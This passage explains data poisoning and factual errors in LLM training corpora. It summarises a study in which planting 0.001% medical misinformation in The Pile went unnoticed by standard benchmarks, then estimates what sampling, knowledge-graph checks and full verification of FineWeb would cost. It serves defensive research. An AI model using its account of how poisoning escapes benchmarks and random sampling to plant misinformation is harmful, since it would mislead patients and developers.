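A corpus with a low overall error rate can still contain a dangerous concentration of errors. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied this using The Pile, a public text collection that many developers have used for training. They replaced 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as the original models on standard tests. According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them increased by 4.8%.

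Alber and colleagues also examined where medical terms appear in The Pile. Most were in PubMed Central and PubMed abstracts, which are collections of biomedical research. Terms such as those for depression, strokes and blood pressure occurred most often, while the names of specific drugs were among the rarest. These counts show which parts of the corpus a model's medical knowledge could come from, but not how much of the original medical text was false. The 0.001% is the amount that the researchers added themselves.

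An ordinary random sample would almost certainly miss contamination on this scale. If one claim in 100,000 were planted, a sample of 1,000 claims would contain no planted claims 99% of the time. A sample would need about 300,000 claims to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling by subject is more efficient. If medical claims made up 1% of the corpus and contained all the planted ones, a sample of about 3,000 medical claims would give the same chance.

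Alber and colleagues also checked the models' answers. They compared medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of known relations between things such as drugs and diseases. This method caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and 81.3% of what it flagged was harmful. Checking only what a model writes involves fewer claims than checking the training text. But the method depends on the database covering the subject, which is more realistic for established medicine than for the whole web.

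### Estimating the rate and cleaning the corpus

A sample is enough to estimate how much of a corpus is false, but removing the false claims requires checking every claim. If we assume, for illustration, that FineWeb contains one claim for every 30 tokens and that checking a claim costs a tenth of a cent, then its 15 trillion tokens contain 500 billion claims, and checking them all would cost $500 million. Checking a sample of 1,000 claims would cost $1.

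The density of claims could be much higher. Semnani and colleagues obtained 89,300 atomic claims from 10,000 Wikipedia passages of at most 320 characters, or at least one claim per nine tokens or so. At that density, FineWeb would contain about 1.7 trillion claims, and checking them would cost $1.7 billion. Ordinary web pages probably contain fewer claims per line than an encyclopedia, since they include more requests, advertisements and opinions.

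It isn't feasible for people to check every claim in a corpus this large. The paid annotators in the Wikipedia study took an average of 6.5 minutes per claim and earned at least $16 an hour, or about $1.70 a claim, even though a program had already collected the evidence for them. At that rate, checking a sample of 1,000 claims would cost around $1,700, but checking 500 billion would cost more than $860 billion. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* also describes expert screening of whole training sets as impractical and prohibitively expensive.

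A verifier's mistakes also matter more when cleaning a corpus than when estimating its share of false claims. A formula can correct the estimate without identifying which claims the verifier got wrong, but a developer cleaning the corpus needs to know which flagged claims to keep. Suppose the verifier that catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones checked all 500 billion claims, of which 25 billion were false. Deleting everything it flagged would remove 20 billion false claims and nearly 24 billion true ones. The share of false claims would fall from 5% to about 1.1%, but 5 billion of them would remain.
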